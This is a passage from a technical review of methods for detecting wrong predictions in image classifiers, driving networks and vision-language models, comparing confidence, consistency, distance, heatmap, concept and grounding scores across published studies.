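The best evidence that consistency can add information beyond confidence comes from the weakest attack, where it scored 0.83 against 0.37 for MSP. That result measures detection of attacked images, not wrong predictions, but consistency also ranked errors much better than MSP when attacked and unaltered images were mixed (0.87 against 0.32). Under stronger attacks, MSP scores poorly only because it tends to rank attacked images as more confident than unaltered ones. Reversing the ranking identifies attacked images better than consistency does. However, the reversed score isn't reliable in general, because on ordinary images it would flag the predictions most likely to be right.

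Measuring how far the altered copies moved the network's internal features worked better than the consistency score, which uses the network's labels. The feature-based measure gave AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.94.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to make the wrong prediction stable. When Kalita and Singh gave stability a large weight in the attack, the consistency score's AUROC for detecting attacked images fell to 0.09 at 4/255, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the prediction. They conclude that an attacker can rarely fool the network and keep the prediction stable at the same time. A moderate weight was a better compromise for the attacker, with 86% of attacks succeeding at 8/255 and detection AUROC falling from 0.76 to 0.67. They tested only one such attack, on four networks, and do not claim that the check is robust to stronger ones.

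Consistency also fails when confidence is misleading for a reason that the alterations don't affect. In one experiment, the training set kept only 2% of its photographs of birds and cats. The network then recognised 9% of birds and cats, yet on average 82% of the altered copies were given the same label as the original. Alterations such as brightening a photograph don't correct the bias against birds and cats that the network learned in training.

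The study has other limits. Most of the images were small, and the networks trained on large photographs had only their final layer retrained. The alterations were mild, but strengthening them worsened the score from 0.903 to 0.755 at the strongest setting. A vision-language model, not a person, checked a sample of the altered images to confirm that they still showed the same thing.

### Distance from the training examples

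Another kind of check examines the internal features that the network computes just before its logits. Shin and Kim argue that MSP misses some changes in these features. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, represents each image with 768 features. At any point in this 768-dimensional space, MSP rises fastest in one direction, and a small step in any of the 767 perpendicular directions leaves it almost unchanged. For example, if two features a and b determine a margin of 2a + b, adding 1 to a and subtracting 2 from b leaves the margin unchanged.

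The number 767 makes this argument look stronger than it is, because any score that reduces 768 features to one number has the same property, including the score that Shin and Kim propose as a remedy. The result is also local, since the direction in which MSP rises fastest differs from image to image. It establishes that another score could contain information MSP lacks, but not that this information is related to errors.

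Their method, CANARY, works as follows:

1. Record the features of all the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and remove them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions, called the residual.
3. For a new image, find the training images of the predicted class whose residuals are closest to its own. The distance to the 100th closest measures how unusual the image is for that class.
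4. Convert the distance to a typicality score, t, which is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert MSP to a percentile, m, in the same way, so that a high value of either one is reassuring.
5. Combine the two as w ln m + (1 − w) ln t, choosing the weight w on labelled validation images.

Step 2 removes the directions that mostly distinguish one class from another, on the theory that MSP already reflects them. The weight w determines how much an unusual residual affects the combined score. Suppose an image has m = 0.60 and t falls from 0.50 to 0.01. If w is 0.95, as for ViT-B/16, this lowers the combined score as much as a drop in m from 0.60 to 0.49 would. If w is 0.70, it lowers the score as much as a drop in m from 0.60 to 0.11.

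Shin and Kim compared several ways of measuring distance, both alone and in combination with MSP. Used alone, the distance to images of the predicted class had an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than the distance to training images of any class. When each was combined with MSP, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points on every network. Most of the advantage was redundant because an image that partly resembles another class tends to have a low MSP as well as being unusual for its predicted class.

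The remaining 0.2 points still mattered on some images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, adding the distance to the predicted class improved ViT-B/16's error ranking over MSP alone, while adding the distance to images of any class made it worse.

CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 comparisons, but many of the gains were tiny. The table gives each network's average over 77 distribution shifts and orders the networks by how well MSP ranked errors on ordinary images.

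| Network | MSP, ordinary images | MSP, shifted images | CANARY, shifted images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

A gain of 0.0008 means that only 8 more of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction are in the correct order. The largest gain, 0.028, was for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects.

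The near-perfect record is also less surprising because the combined score, with a weight of 0.95, is almost identical to MSP and has little room to do worse. The 385 comparisons are far from independent, since 75 of the 77 shifts for each network apply 15 types of corruption, at five levels of severity, to the same photographs.

The worse MSP ranks errors on ordinary labelled images, the more CANARY tends to help on shifted ones. This pattern in the table is more useful than the count of wins because a developer can use it to predict the benefit. The pattern also held for two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. The version whose errors MSP ranked better gained 0.08 percentage points under shift, and the other gained 0.42.

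CANARY takes only about 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card, so even a small gain may be worth having. But it can't detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. If a grassy background made a camel's features look like those of an ordinary cow, the distance would be small and the image would pass.

These results also show why it matters whether "the same confidence" means the same MSP or the same full set of logits. ViT-B/16 produces 1,000 logits from 768 features, so the logits can determine the features exactly. When they do, CANARY's distance is a function of the logits, so it can add information to MSP but not to the full set of logits. A consistency check can add information even to the full set, because it shows how the network responds to altered copies of the image, and the original logits don't always determine those responses. In practice, nobody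 knows the best way to turn 1,000 logits into one confidence score, so the fair comparison is with the simple scores that developers would otherwise use.

### Trust scores and learned error predictors

The trust score (Jiang and colleagues, 2018) also uses distances to training examples, dividing the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class. If a photograph labelled "cow" is 2 units from the cows and 6 from the camels, its trust score is 3. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.33. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) lists the trust score among measures that can independently validate a classifier's predictions. The score is not fully independent when the distances come from the classifier's own features, because a network that confuses camels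 on grass with cows may also place them close together.

In Shin and Kim's tests, the trust score was worse than MSP on average for ViT-B/16 (0.826 against 0.854), ConvNeXt-B (0.836 against 0.853) and EfficientNet-B4 (0.807 against 0.832). It matched or beat MSP in only 17 of the 385 comparisons by AUROC, but in 130 by AURC measured relative to a perfect ranking. AURC puts more weight on confident errors, so the trust score may be better at detecting those and worse at ordering everything else. If so, combining it with MSP could be reasonable, but these figures are for the trust score alone.

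A developer can train a second model to predict the first model's errors instead of choosing a formula. Bonnier (2025), in *Error Detection for Multimodal Classification*, does this with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts labelled validation examples into small groups, using the classifier's internal features and softmax probabilities. A new input's estimated chance of error is the error rate in the group it falls into, averaged over the trees. If the classifier got 6 of the 20 validation examples in a group wrong, that tree's estimate is 30%.

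This method, EDIP, had the highest AUROC in 15 of 26 combinations of classifier and dataset. Its average rank among ten methods was 1.6, compared with 3.4 for MSP. The advantage came from datasets that combine text with tables of numbers and categories. On the only dataset with images, which pairs photographs of five kinds of food with text, EDIP and MSP both had an AUROC of 0.912 with one classifier, and had 0.893 and 0.894, respectively, with the other.

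Bonnier also trained the forest without the internal features, to measure what they contributed. On one dataset, AUROC fell from 0.874 to 0.790, but plain MSP scored 0.871 on the same predictions. The features therefore added at most 0.003 to what MSP could already do, and most of the drop came from the forest making poor use of the probabilities. A check should be compared with the best simple confidence score, because a learned model that uses confidence badly can make the check look more informative than it is.

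Learned predictors also need examples of errors. A classifier that is 98% accurate provides only about 20 mistakes to learn from in 1,000 validation images. Bonnier did not test EDIP under distribution shift. If nearly all the validation photographs of grass contain cows, the forest has little chance to learn that grass can mislead the classifier.

### When confidence leaves room

A second check can help when MSP ranks errors poorly even on ordinary images, as CANARY's larger gains suggest. Developers can measure how well MSP ranks errors before deployment. A second check can also help when something distorts confidence after deployment and the check responds to that distortion, as blurring does to noise. This case is harder to plan for because developers have to anticipate the distortion.

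In the cow and camel network, the value of a second check can depend heavily on where it is used. Suppose a perfectly faithful heatmap shows whether each "cow" prediction rests on the animal or on the grass, and two groups of photographs all have a margin of 2.5. In the first group, close-ups with no background, the animal contributes the full 2.5. In the second, the animal contributes −1.0 and the grass contributes 3.5. If the network has learned the correct weights for its training collection, 92% of the photographs in each group are cows in that collection. The heatmap separates the groups perfectly, but it adds no information about reliability beyond confidence because both groups have the same error rate.

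At the zoo that keeps both animals on grass, predictions on close-ups are still right 92% of the time, but predictions based on the grass are right only 27% of the time. The same heatmap from the same network now detects errors very well, although a developer who tested it only on photographs from the original collection would have concluded that it was useless.

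## Do explanation-based checks find errors in image classifiers and driving systems?

When a medical network is moved to a new hospital, the relation between where its evidence lies in an image and whether its answers are right may change, even though the network stays the same. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help find errors after such a move. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ran both networks on 21,834 other X-rays from NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi. They counted each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding, such as pneumonia, as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

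### Heatmaps at three hospitals

The check was anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the heatmap inside the chest divided by the chest's share of the image. Before the analysis, the team committed to three predictions:

- Maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Wrong flags would have less concentrated maps than right ones.
- Adding enrichment to the network's confidence would improve failure detection at a new hospital.

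The team chose its tests in advance, which helps because some combination of the two networks, three sites, three explainers and twelve findings would probably have looked good by chance.

The table gives AUROCs for separating right flags from wrong ones, using Grad-CAM maps. "Combined confidence" uses the margin and the agreement between the network's outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image. The team combined the scores with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score from labelled examples. They fitted the weights on half of the NIH test patients and tested them on the other half and at the other two sites.

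| Site and network | Margin | Enrichment | Combined confidence | Combined confidence plus enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, DenseNet | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| NIH, transformer | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Stanford, DenseNet | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Stanford, transformer | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Hanoi, DenseNet | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Hanoi, transformer | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

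Enrichment performed close to chance in five of the six rows. Adding it to confidence raised AUROC by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site. That limit applies to a detector calibrated at the training hospital, as is usual when a developer ships a finished product.

Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a network confidently flags a disease the patient doesn't have because it found strong evidence for the disease, usually in the chest, where the evidence for a correct flag also lies.

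The DenseNet's maps were more useful in Hanoi, where enrichment alone had an AUROC of 0.618, but adding enrichment also did the most harm there. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the regression gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). In Hanoi, more concentrated maps tended to accompany correct flags, and the best weight would have been positive (+0.348). The detector from NIH therefore lowered its score for many Hanoi flags when it should have raised it.

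Learning new weights from Hanoi's own labels fixed the sign, but enrichment then raised the DenseNet's AUROC by only 0.009. The confidence interval ran from −0.008 to 0.024, so a small benefit remains possible. The plain margin had the highest AUROC of any score in the table for Hanoi, which suggests that a developer who can't recalibrate there would do best to use it unchanged.

A hospital with time to act on only half of the DenseNet's flags could choose those with the highest enrichment or those with the largest margins. In Hanoi, 50.3% of the flags chosen by enrichment were false, compared with 42.1% of those chosen by margin. At NIH, choosing by enrichment was worse than keeping every flag (64.8% false, compared with 63.6%).

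### How the relation can reverse

The reversal also appeared with LIME and SHAP, so Grad-CAM is not the cause. On smaller samples of X-rays, the AUROC of LIME enrichment for the DenseNet rose from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi, and that of SHAP enrichment rose from 0.454 to 0.556.

Much of the reversal probably comes from which findings the network flagged at each hospital and how often each was wrong. The DenseNet's maps for an enlarged heart are naturally concentrated (a median enrichment of 1.94 at NIH), while those for infiltration, a hazy shadow in the lung, are more diffuse (1.44). Suppose enrichment is always 1.9 for an enlarged heart and 1.4 for infiltration, whether the flag is right or wrong. It then contains no information about any single finding. Here are two invented hospitals with 100 flags of each kind:

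| | Right heart flags | Right infiltration flags | AUROC of enrichment, all flags together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Hospital B | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.75 |

High enrichment looks like a good sign at hospital B only because heart flags there are usually correct. Someone who already knew how often each type of flag was correct would learn nothing more from the heatmap.

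The real data largely fit this account. Chapagai and colleagues also computed a separate AUROC for each finding wherever a site had at least 20 right and 20 wrong flags. The DenseNet's median was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer together than the pooled figures of 0.484 and 0.618. Enrichment was reliably better than chance in 3 of the DenseNet's 20 combinations of finding and site, and in none of the transformer's 23. The margin was better than chance in 14 of the DenseNet's combinations and 18 of the transformer's.

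Label errors may also have contributed. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' written reports, so some "wrong" flags at NIH are probably real findings that the labels omit. Those flags would count as errors despite having good heatmaps. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label.

The maps changed between hospitals, but not always as predicted. The DenseNet's maps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and for four of ten in Hanoi. The transformer's maps became more concentrated overall at Stanford. Staff could therefore use heatmaps from many patients to detect that something about the images has changed, but the direction of the change doesn't show whether the decisions are less reliable.

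### Missed findings

A network also fails when it doesn't flag a disease that is present. Among unflagged findings, the DenseNet's enrichment had AUROCs of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. These are well below 0.5, so a concentrated map was a sign that the network might have missed a disease. Reversing the score gives AUROCs of 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779.

These are probably near misses, where the evidence was strong enough to form a clear spot but too weak to cross the threshold. The margin, which already measures how close a decision came to the threshold, did clearly better than reversed enrichment at NIH (0.830) and in Hanoi (0.842), and about the same at Stanford (0.697). With weights from NIH, adding enrichment raised AUROC by at most 0.002 for the DenseNet and 0.008 for the transformer.

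Local labels helped more here than they did with flags. After the team learned new weights at each site, enrichment added 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. These are the study's best results for heatmaps, although they come from an analysis the team added later. A hospital would have to label its own X-rays for this benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think it should use those labels to re-tune the thresholds and confidence scores instead.

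The study is a preprint, and it tested only one way of reducing a map to a number. Comparing the map with the usual location of each disease might work better, as might measuring disagreement between explainers. The study also didn't try attribution methods designed for transformers. But a lack of data is unlikely to explain the null result, because the NIH test alone included more than 9,000 flags for each network, most of them wrong.

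### Ranking concepts instead of regions

An explanation can also consist of visible features that people have words for. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, propose a check of this kind called ORCA. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and phrases into vectors and measures how similar they are. CLIP normally classifies a photograph by finding the class name most similar to it. ORCA compares the photograph with descriptions of each class instead, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel:

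1. Write a list of K descriptions for every class. Nguyen and colleagues used between 10 and 25 per class, many of them from the language model GPT-3.5.
2. Measure how similar the photograph is to every description of every class.
3. Keep the K descriptions with the highest similarity.
4. Predict the class that has the most descriptions among those K. The confidence score is the share that belong to it.

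If all the top descriptions are about camels, the confidence is 1. If some are about cows, the confidence is lower. A second version, ORCA-R, gives more weight to higher-ranked descriptions. The description in place i has a weight proportional to log(K + 2 − i), and the weights add up to 1. With K = 3, they are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22. If the top two descriptions are about camels and the third is about cows, ORCA-R predicts "camel" with a confidence of 0.78. If the cow description comes first, the prediction is still "camel", but the confidence falls to 0.56.

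The next table compares ORCA-R with two versions of MSP, all using CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image network. One version of MSP uses class names, and the other uses the same descriptions as ORCA-R but averages the similarities for each class. EuroSAT and RESISC45 contain satellite and aerial images of land.

| Dataset | MSP, class names | MSP, averaged descriptions | ORCA-R | Accuracy, class names | Accuracy, ORCA-R |
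|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.812 | 0.825 | 0.834 | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.809 | 58.4% | 63.2% |
| EuroSAT | 0.764 | 0.739 | 0.776 | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| RESISC45 | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.782 | 55.6% | 59.1% |

ORCA-R has a higher AUROC than MSP with class names on every dataset, by 0.001 to 0.022. On ImageNet, nearly all of the gain comes from using descriptions, since MSP with averaged descriptions scores only 0.001 lower. The ranking helps most on EuroSAT, where it raises AUROC by 0.036 over MSP with averaged descriptions. With a different image network, ResNet-101, the increase on EuroSAT is 0.041.

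ORCA changes the predictions as well as the confidence, so each column has a different set of errors to detect. On EuroSAT, for example, ORCA-R is right half the time and MSP with class names 41% of the time. A higher AUROC might therefore mean that the confidence score is better, or that the remaining errors are easier to detect.

Nguyen and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the share of wrong predictions accepted when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of correct ones. The best version of ORCA still accepted 69.2% of wrong predictions on ImageNet and 71.3% on EuroSAT, down from 72.9% and 80.2% with MSP and class names.

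One of the paper's examples shows how ORCA can catch a confident mistake. CLIP labeled a photograph of a ship "automobile" with high confidence because a road was visible. ORCA's confidence was much lower because its top descriptions included both automobile features ("four wheels", "road vehicle") and truck features ("trailer", "cargo area"). CLIP had matched "four wheels" to a picture of a ship, so a high similarity to a description doesn't show that the feature is present. If the road had matched only the automobile descriptions, ORCA would also have been confidently wrong.

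### How much of the image does a prediction need?

Another approach measures how much evidence a prediction needs, regardless of where that evidence is in the image. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriX+, a system that looks for a set of pixels sufficient to guarantee the prediction even if every other pixel changes by up to a fixed amount.

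VeriX+ uses verification software to prove that no permitted change to the pixels outside its explanation can alter the label, whereas LIME and SHAP rely on a sample of altered images. It starts with the pixels that seem least important and tests whether they can all vary at once without changing the label. Pixels that pass are free to vary, and those that fail stay in the explanation. The explanation is minimal in the sense that the guarantee would fail if any one of its pixels could also vary.

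For one handwritten "2", the explanation contained 137 of the image's 784 pixels. The other 647 could each become up to 5% lighter or darker, in any combination, and the network would still classify the image as a "2".

A large explanation of this kind can be a sign that the prediction is wrong. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones, likely because a prediction with a narrow lead can tolerate fewer changes. Explanation size therefore probably provides some of the same information as the margin, which measures the lead directly.

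VeriX+ did best at spotting unfamiliar images. Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier greyscale pictures of everyday objects and traffic signs. Explanation size distinguished these from digits with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.98, higher than the network's maximum confidence achieved. For finding wrong predictions, they tested 500 right and 500 wrong predictions on each of two datasets, and describe explanation size only as "competitive" with confidence. Classifiers that used both scores separated right from wrong predictions with 82% accuracy for digits and 73% for traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%. We can't tell from these accuracies how much explanation size added to confidence.

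The method is also far too slow for most uses. The convolutional digit network has only four channels in each convolutional layer, yet one explanation took an average of 42 seconds. For a similarly small network on CIFAR-10 images, it took more than six minutes.

A small explanation doesn't mean the reasoning is sound. If a skin classifier relied entirely on a ruler in the photo, the ruler's pixels might be enough to guarantee the diagnosis. The explanation would then be small, and the prediction would look reliable.

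*GAIA*, a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues, also uses explanations to spot unfamiliar images, by looking for abnormalities in gradient-based attributions. Chapagai and colleagues cite it as work on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, so it is not evidence that abnormal attributions reveal ordinary mistakes. A method can be much better at one of these tasks than the other, as the Mahalanobis distance was on ultrasound images.

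### Heatmaps as a warning for self-driving cars

Researchers have tested whether heatmaps can be used to warn that a car is about to leave the road. Most of this work, from the early 2020s, uses DAVE-2, a small network that NVIDIA introduced in 2016. It takes an image from a front camera and outputs a steering angle. Current driving systems do much more than keep a car in its lane, so the results are mainly useful for comparing warning methods.

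SelfOracle, from 2020, checks only the camera image. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on images of sunny driving reconstructs a snowy road badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. SelfOracle has no access to the steering network, so it can't detect faults in that network.

ThirdEye (2022) attempted to solve this problem by computing a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the steering and reducing it to a single number. One version averages the heatmap's pixels, and another measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the heatmap. The best version uses the heatmap's "derivative", presumably how much it changes from one frame to the next. ThirdEye then compares the number with its usual range in normal driving. Nobody has to specify that the evidence should lie on the lane markings, but if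 a network always steered by the trees, its heatmaps would look normal.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both systems with deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A steering angle has no softmax probability, so the paper measured uncertainty by how much the predicted angles varied. If five networks predict angles between 2 and 3 degrees, they largely agree, but if their predictions range from −10 to 15 degrees, the car is probably in an unfamiliar situation.

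The test used driving simulator recordings that included 265 failures in which the car left the road. Some happened in bad weather or at night, and others happened in sunshine because the researchers had deliberately made the steering networks faulty. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of failures that a method predicted, followed by the percentage of its alarms that were correct. The figures are averages over alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure.

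| Method | Severe weather or darkness | Milder rain, fog or snow | Faulty steering network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye (heatmaps) | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 |
| SelfOracle (image reconstruction) | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 / 42 | 89 / 91 | 92 / 100 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 98 |

Heatmaps provided information that the camera images lacked. ThirdEye predicted 95% of the failures from faulty networks, compared with 57% for SelfOracle. But ThirdEye also gave many false alarms, while the ensembles predicted about as many of these failures with almost no false alarms.

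Across all three groups, ensembles of 5 and 50 networks predicted 94% of failures, compared with 88% for ThirdEye and 79% for SelfOracle. The paper's claim that uncertainty methods detected 6–15% more failures comes from these differences of 6 and 15 percentage points. The claim doesn't hold for dropout, which predicted between 88% and 92% of failures, depending on the number of passes.

The alarms also had different thresholds. Grewal and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's scores during normal driving and set the threshold so that a chosen share of normal scores would fall below it. They reported each method at the share that worked best for it, which was 95% for ThirdEye and 99.9% for the ensembles. At one score per second, a 95% threshold would be expected to give a false alarm every 20 seconds of normal driving, which no driver would tolerate for long, and a 99.9% threshold would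 give one about every 17 minutes.

ThirdEye was also slow, taking about 105 times as long as an ensemble. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. If the comparison refers to that ensemble, a car at 30 miles per hour would travel about 3.5 metres while ThirdEye computed one heatmap.

I would be cautious about the ensembles' success with faulty networks. The ensemble members were newly trained, healthy networks, and the failures came from existing recordings, so the members seem to have disagreed about images recorded while a faulty network was driving, not about that network's own decisions. When a car drifts towards the verge, its camera records the road from an unusual angle, which may be enough to make healthy networks disagree. This disagreement could still be a useful alarm, but it does not measure the driving network's confidence.

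### Checking the steering against a mirror image

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, tested an alarm that needs neither heatmaps nor extra networks. Their system, MarMot, changes the camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering. Mirroring the image should reverse the steering. Making the image slightly darker, blurrier, noisier or higher in contrast should leave the steering almost unchanged. The alarm score is the difference between the expected and actual steering.

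For example, if the network steers 0.30 to the right on an image, it should steer 0.30 to the left on the mirror image. If it steers 0.26 to the left instead, the score is 0.04, and if it steers 0.10 to the right, the score is 0.40. MarMot combines the scores from several recent frames so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm.

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot in the driving simulator and on a small four-wheeled robot that follows a track of coloured tape. They disturbed the robot's camera images digitally, placed obstacles on the track and trained faulty networks. On the robot, MarMot at best detected 65% of the outside disturbances and all of the faulty networks. In the simulator, it detected up to 54% of the disturbances and 88% of the faulty networks. The researchers report that these results were better than or comparable to those of SelfOracle, dropout and an ensemble of ten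 networks.

This seems to conflict with Grewal and colleagues' finding that their ensembles predicted about 90% of failures in rain, fog and snow. Both studies appear to have used the same 30 simulator recordings for these conditions. One likely reason for the difference is that Ayerdi and colleagues set their threshold in proportion to the highest score in the training data, which can be much stricter than a threshold that allows a fixed share of false alarms. Detection rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the false-alarm rates match.

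### Why the studies disagree

In both the X-ray and driving studies, a direct measure of the model's uncertainty did better than heatmaps. The X-ray classifier already provides such a measure in its confidence score. The steering network DAVE-2 has no confidence score, and ThirdEye's heatmaps looked more useful there when the main alternative was SelfOracle, which uses no information from the network. When Grewal and colleagues added a good measure of uncertainty to the comparison, it outperformed the heatmaps.

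The weather tests also make it easy to mistake detecting bad weather for predicting failures. According to the paper's methods, the failures happened in bad weather, while the false alarms came from recordings of sunny driving. A simple rain detector could therefore score very well, even if it raised an alarm throughout every wet journey and gave no indication of when the car would leave the road. The test with faulty networks is better in this respect, because both sets of recordings show sunny driving. Ayerdi and colleagues also recorded runs in which the robot completed its laps despite a disturbance, which are the cases needed to separate the two tasks.

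The methods also differ in what they count as good evidence. An outline of the chest is the same for every disease, so it can't show whether the evidence fits pneumonia better than a collapsed lung. ORCA has a separate list of features for each class, and its confidence falls when features of a rival class rank highly. Like the margin, this confidence measures competition between classes, so it is less surprising that the score can find errors.

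ORCA and MarMot benefit from knowledge that the original model may not have used. ORCA gets its descriptions of a camel from a language model, and MarMot relies on engineers knowing that a mirrored road requires mirrored steering. For CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, Nguyen and colleagues also chose ORCA's most distinctive descriptions by hand. For the larger datasets, they used labelled images to select the descriptions that best matched each class.

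A fair test of such a check would give the baseline the same knowledge. Doing this for ORCA removes most of its advantage on ImageNet, though not on EuroSAT. The descriptions also raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 58.4% to 63.2%, even when the software only averaged them. Using outside knowledge to improve predictions may therefore prevent more errors than using it to check the original ones.

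## Do visual grounding scores catch hallucinations that likelihood and entropy miss?

A VLM captioning a photograph of a table may write "a knife and a fork" when there is only a knife. Mentioning an object that isn't in the image is called an object hallucination. The language prior can make "fork" so probable after "knife" that negative log-likelihood (NLL) and predictive entropy both stay low, and neither flags the error. A grounding score measures how strongly a generated word is tied to the image. If nothing in the photograph supports "fork", the score should flag the word even when the model was confident.

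### Attaching a score to a word

To test a visual grounding score, researchers must find the object words in a caption and decide which are hallucinations. Most use CHAIR, a program from 2018 that matches the caption against a list of object names and synonyms, then checks whether human annotators marked those objects in the image. The images usually come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

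CHAIR matches words without their context, so some of its labels are wrong. If a caption calls an empty park "a great place for people", CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. It also treats the colour orange as the fruit, so Chen, Yang and colleagues left that word out of their main tests in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026). If a photograph shows one person and the caption describes two, CHAIR misses the error because "person" is on the list of objects present.

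An object name can span several tokens, and researchers often score only the first token of the object's first mention in a caption. In *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared token choices for their own detector on the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B. Scoring the first token gave an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.877 for the average over all tokens and 0.863 for the last token. The first token probably works best because once a model has written "skate", the next token "board" follows from the spelling and depends little on the image.

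### Five grounding scores

A VLM cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and processes these vectors together with the text. At every layer, it updates a word's vector using a weighted average of information from the patches and the earlier text. The weights, called attention, are computed in several parallel sets called heads, and the weights in each head add up to 1.

Chen and colleagues tested five scores that use these internal numbers:

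| Score | What it measures for the word "fork" | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|
| SVAR | Total attention to all image patches, summed over a range of layers | low |
| PAS | Total attention to the earlier words of the caption, in one layer | high |
| Contextual Lens | Highest similarity between the word's vector and any patch's vector | low |
| GLSim | Weighted average of the word's similarity to the most relevant patches and to the last token of the prompt | low |
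| Internal Confidence | Highest probability of "fork" when the model's output layer reads a patch's vector | low |

Contextual Lens and GLSim use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. GLSim includes the last token of the prompt because that token's vector can summarise the whole image and the instruction. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, GLSim weights the similarity to this token by 0.6 and the average similarity to 32 patches by 0.4.

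Internal Confidence uses a technique called the logit lens. The output layer normally turns the vector at the end of the text into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the output layer to an image patch's vector instead, which gives the words most closely associated with that patch. If "fork" doesn't have a high probability for any patch at any layer, the word may be hallucinated.

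The two attention scores, SVAR and PAS, can change with a word's position in the caption, because attention to the image and attention to earlier words share a fixed total. Suppose a head always gives 10% of its attention to the instruction. When the caption so far is ten words long, those words receive 20% and the image 70%. When it is a hundred words long, they receive 60% and the image 30%. Both scores would then rate the later word as more likely to be hallucinated, even if the word and the photograph were the same.

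### Word position does almost as well

Chen and colleagues asked six VLMs to describe 5,000 COCO photographs in detail. Between 15% and 26% of the object mentions were hallucinations, depending on the VLM. The researchers compared the grounding scores with NLL, entropy and the position of the word in the caption, treating later words as more likely to be hallucinated. The table gives averages over the six VLMs. AUPR here measures how well a score detects hallucinations, and a random score would get 0.214.

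| Score | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.703 | 0.410 |
| Entropy | 0.719 | 0.422 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.732 | 0.434 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.762 | 0.481 |
| GLSim | 0.795 | 0.493 |
| PAS | 0.812 | 0.487 |
| SVAR | 0.813 | 0.504 |
| Word position | 0.797 | 0.455 |
| Word position divided by caption length | 0.805 | 0.490 |

The grounding scores all beat NLL and entropy on average, the best by a wide margin. But word position also beat both, even though it uses no information about the image or which word was being scored. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by caption length had the highest AUROC of any measure tested, at 0.846.

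An object's position in a caption helps detect hallucinations because they tend to come late. A VLM usually describes the large, obvious objects first and the small ones later, when it is more likely to make mistakes. As the caption grows, the model may also infer new objects from those it has already mentioned.

The grounding scores had a clearer lead on a second dataset, Objects365. Average AUROC there was 0.714 for GLSim and 0.701 for SVAR, compared with 0.660 for position and 0.644 for entropy. On one VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, SVAR scored 0.715 and position only 0.568, so SVAR must have contained information beyond position.

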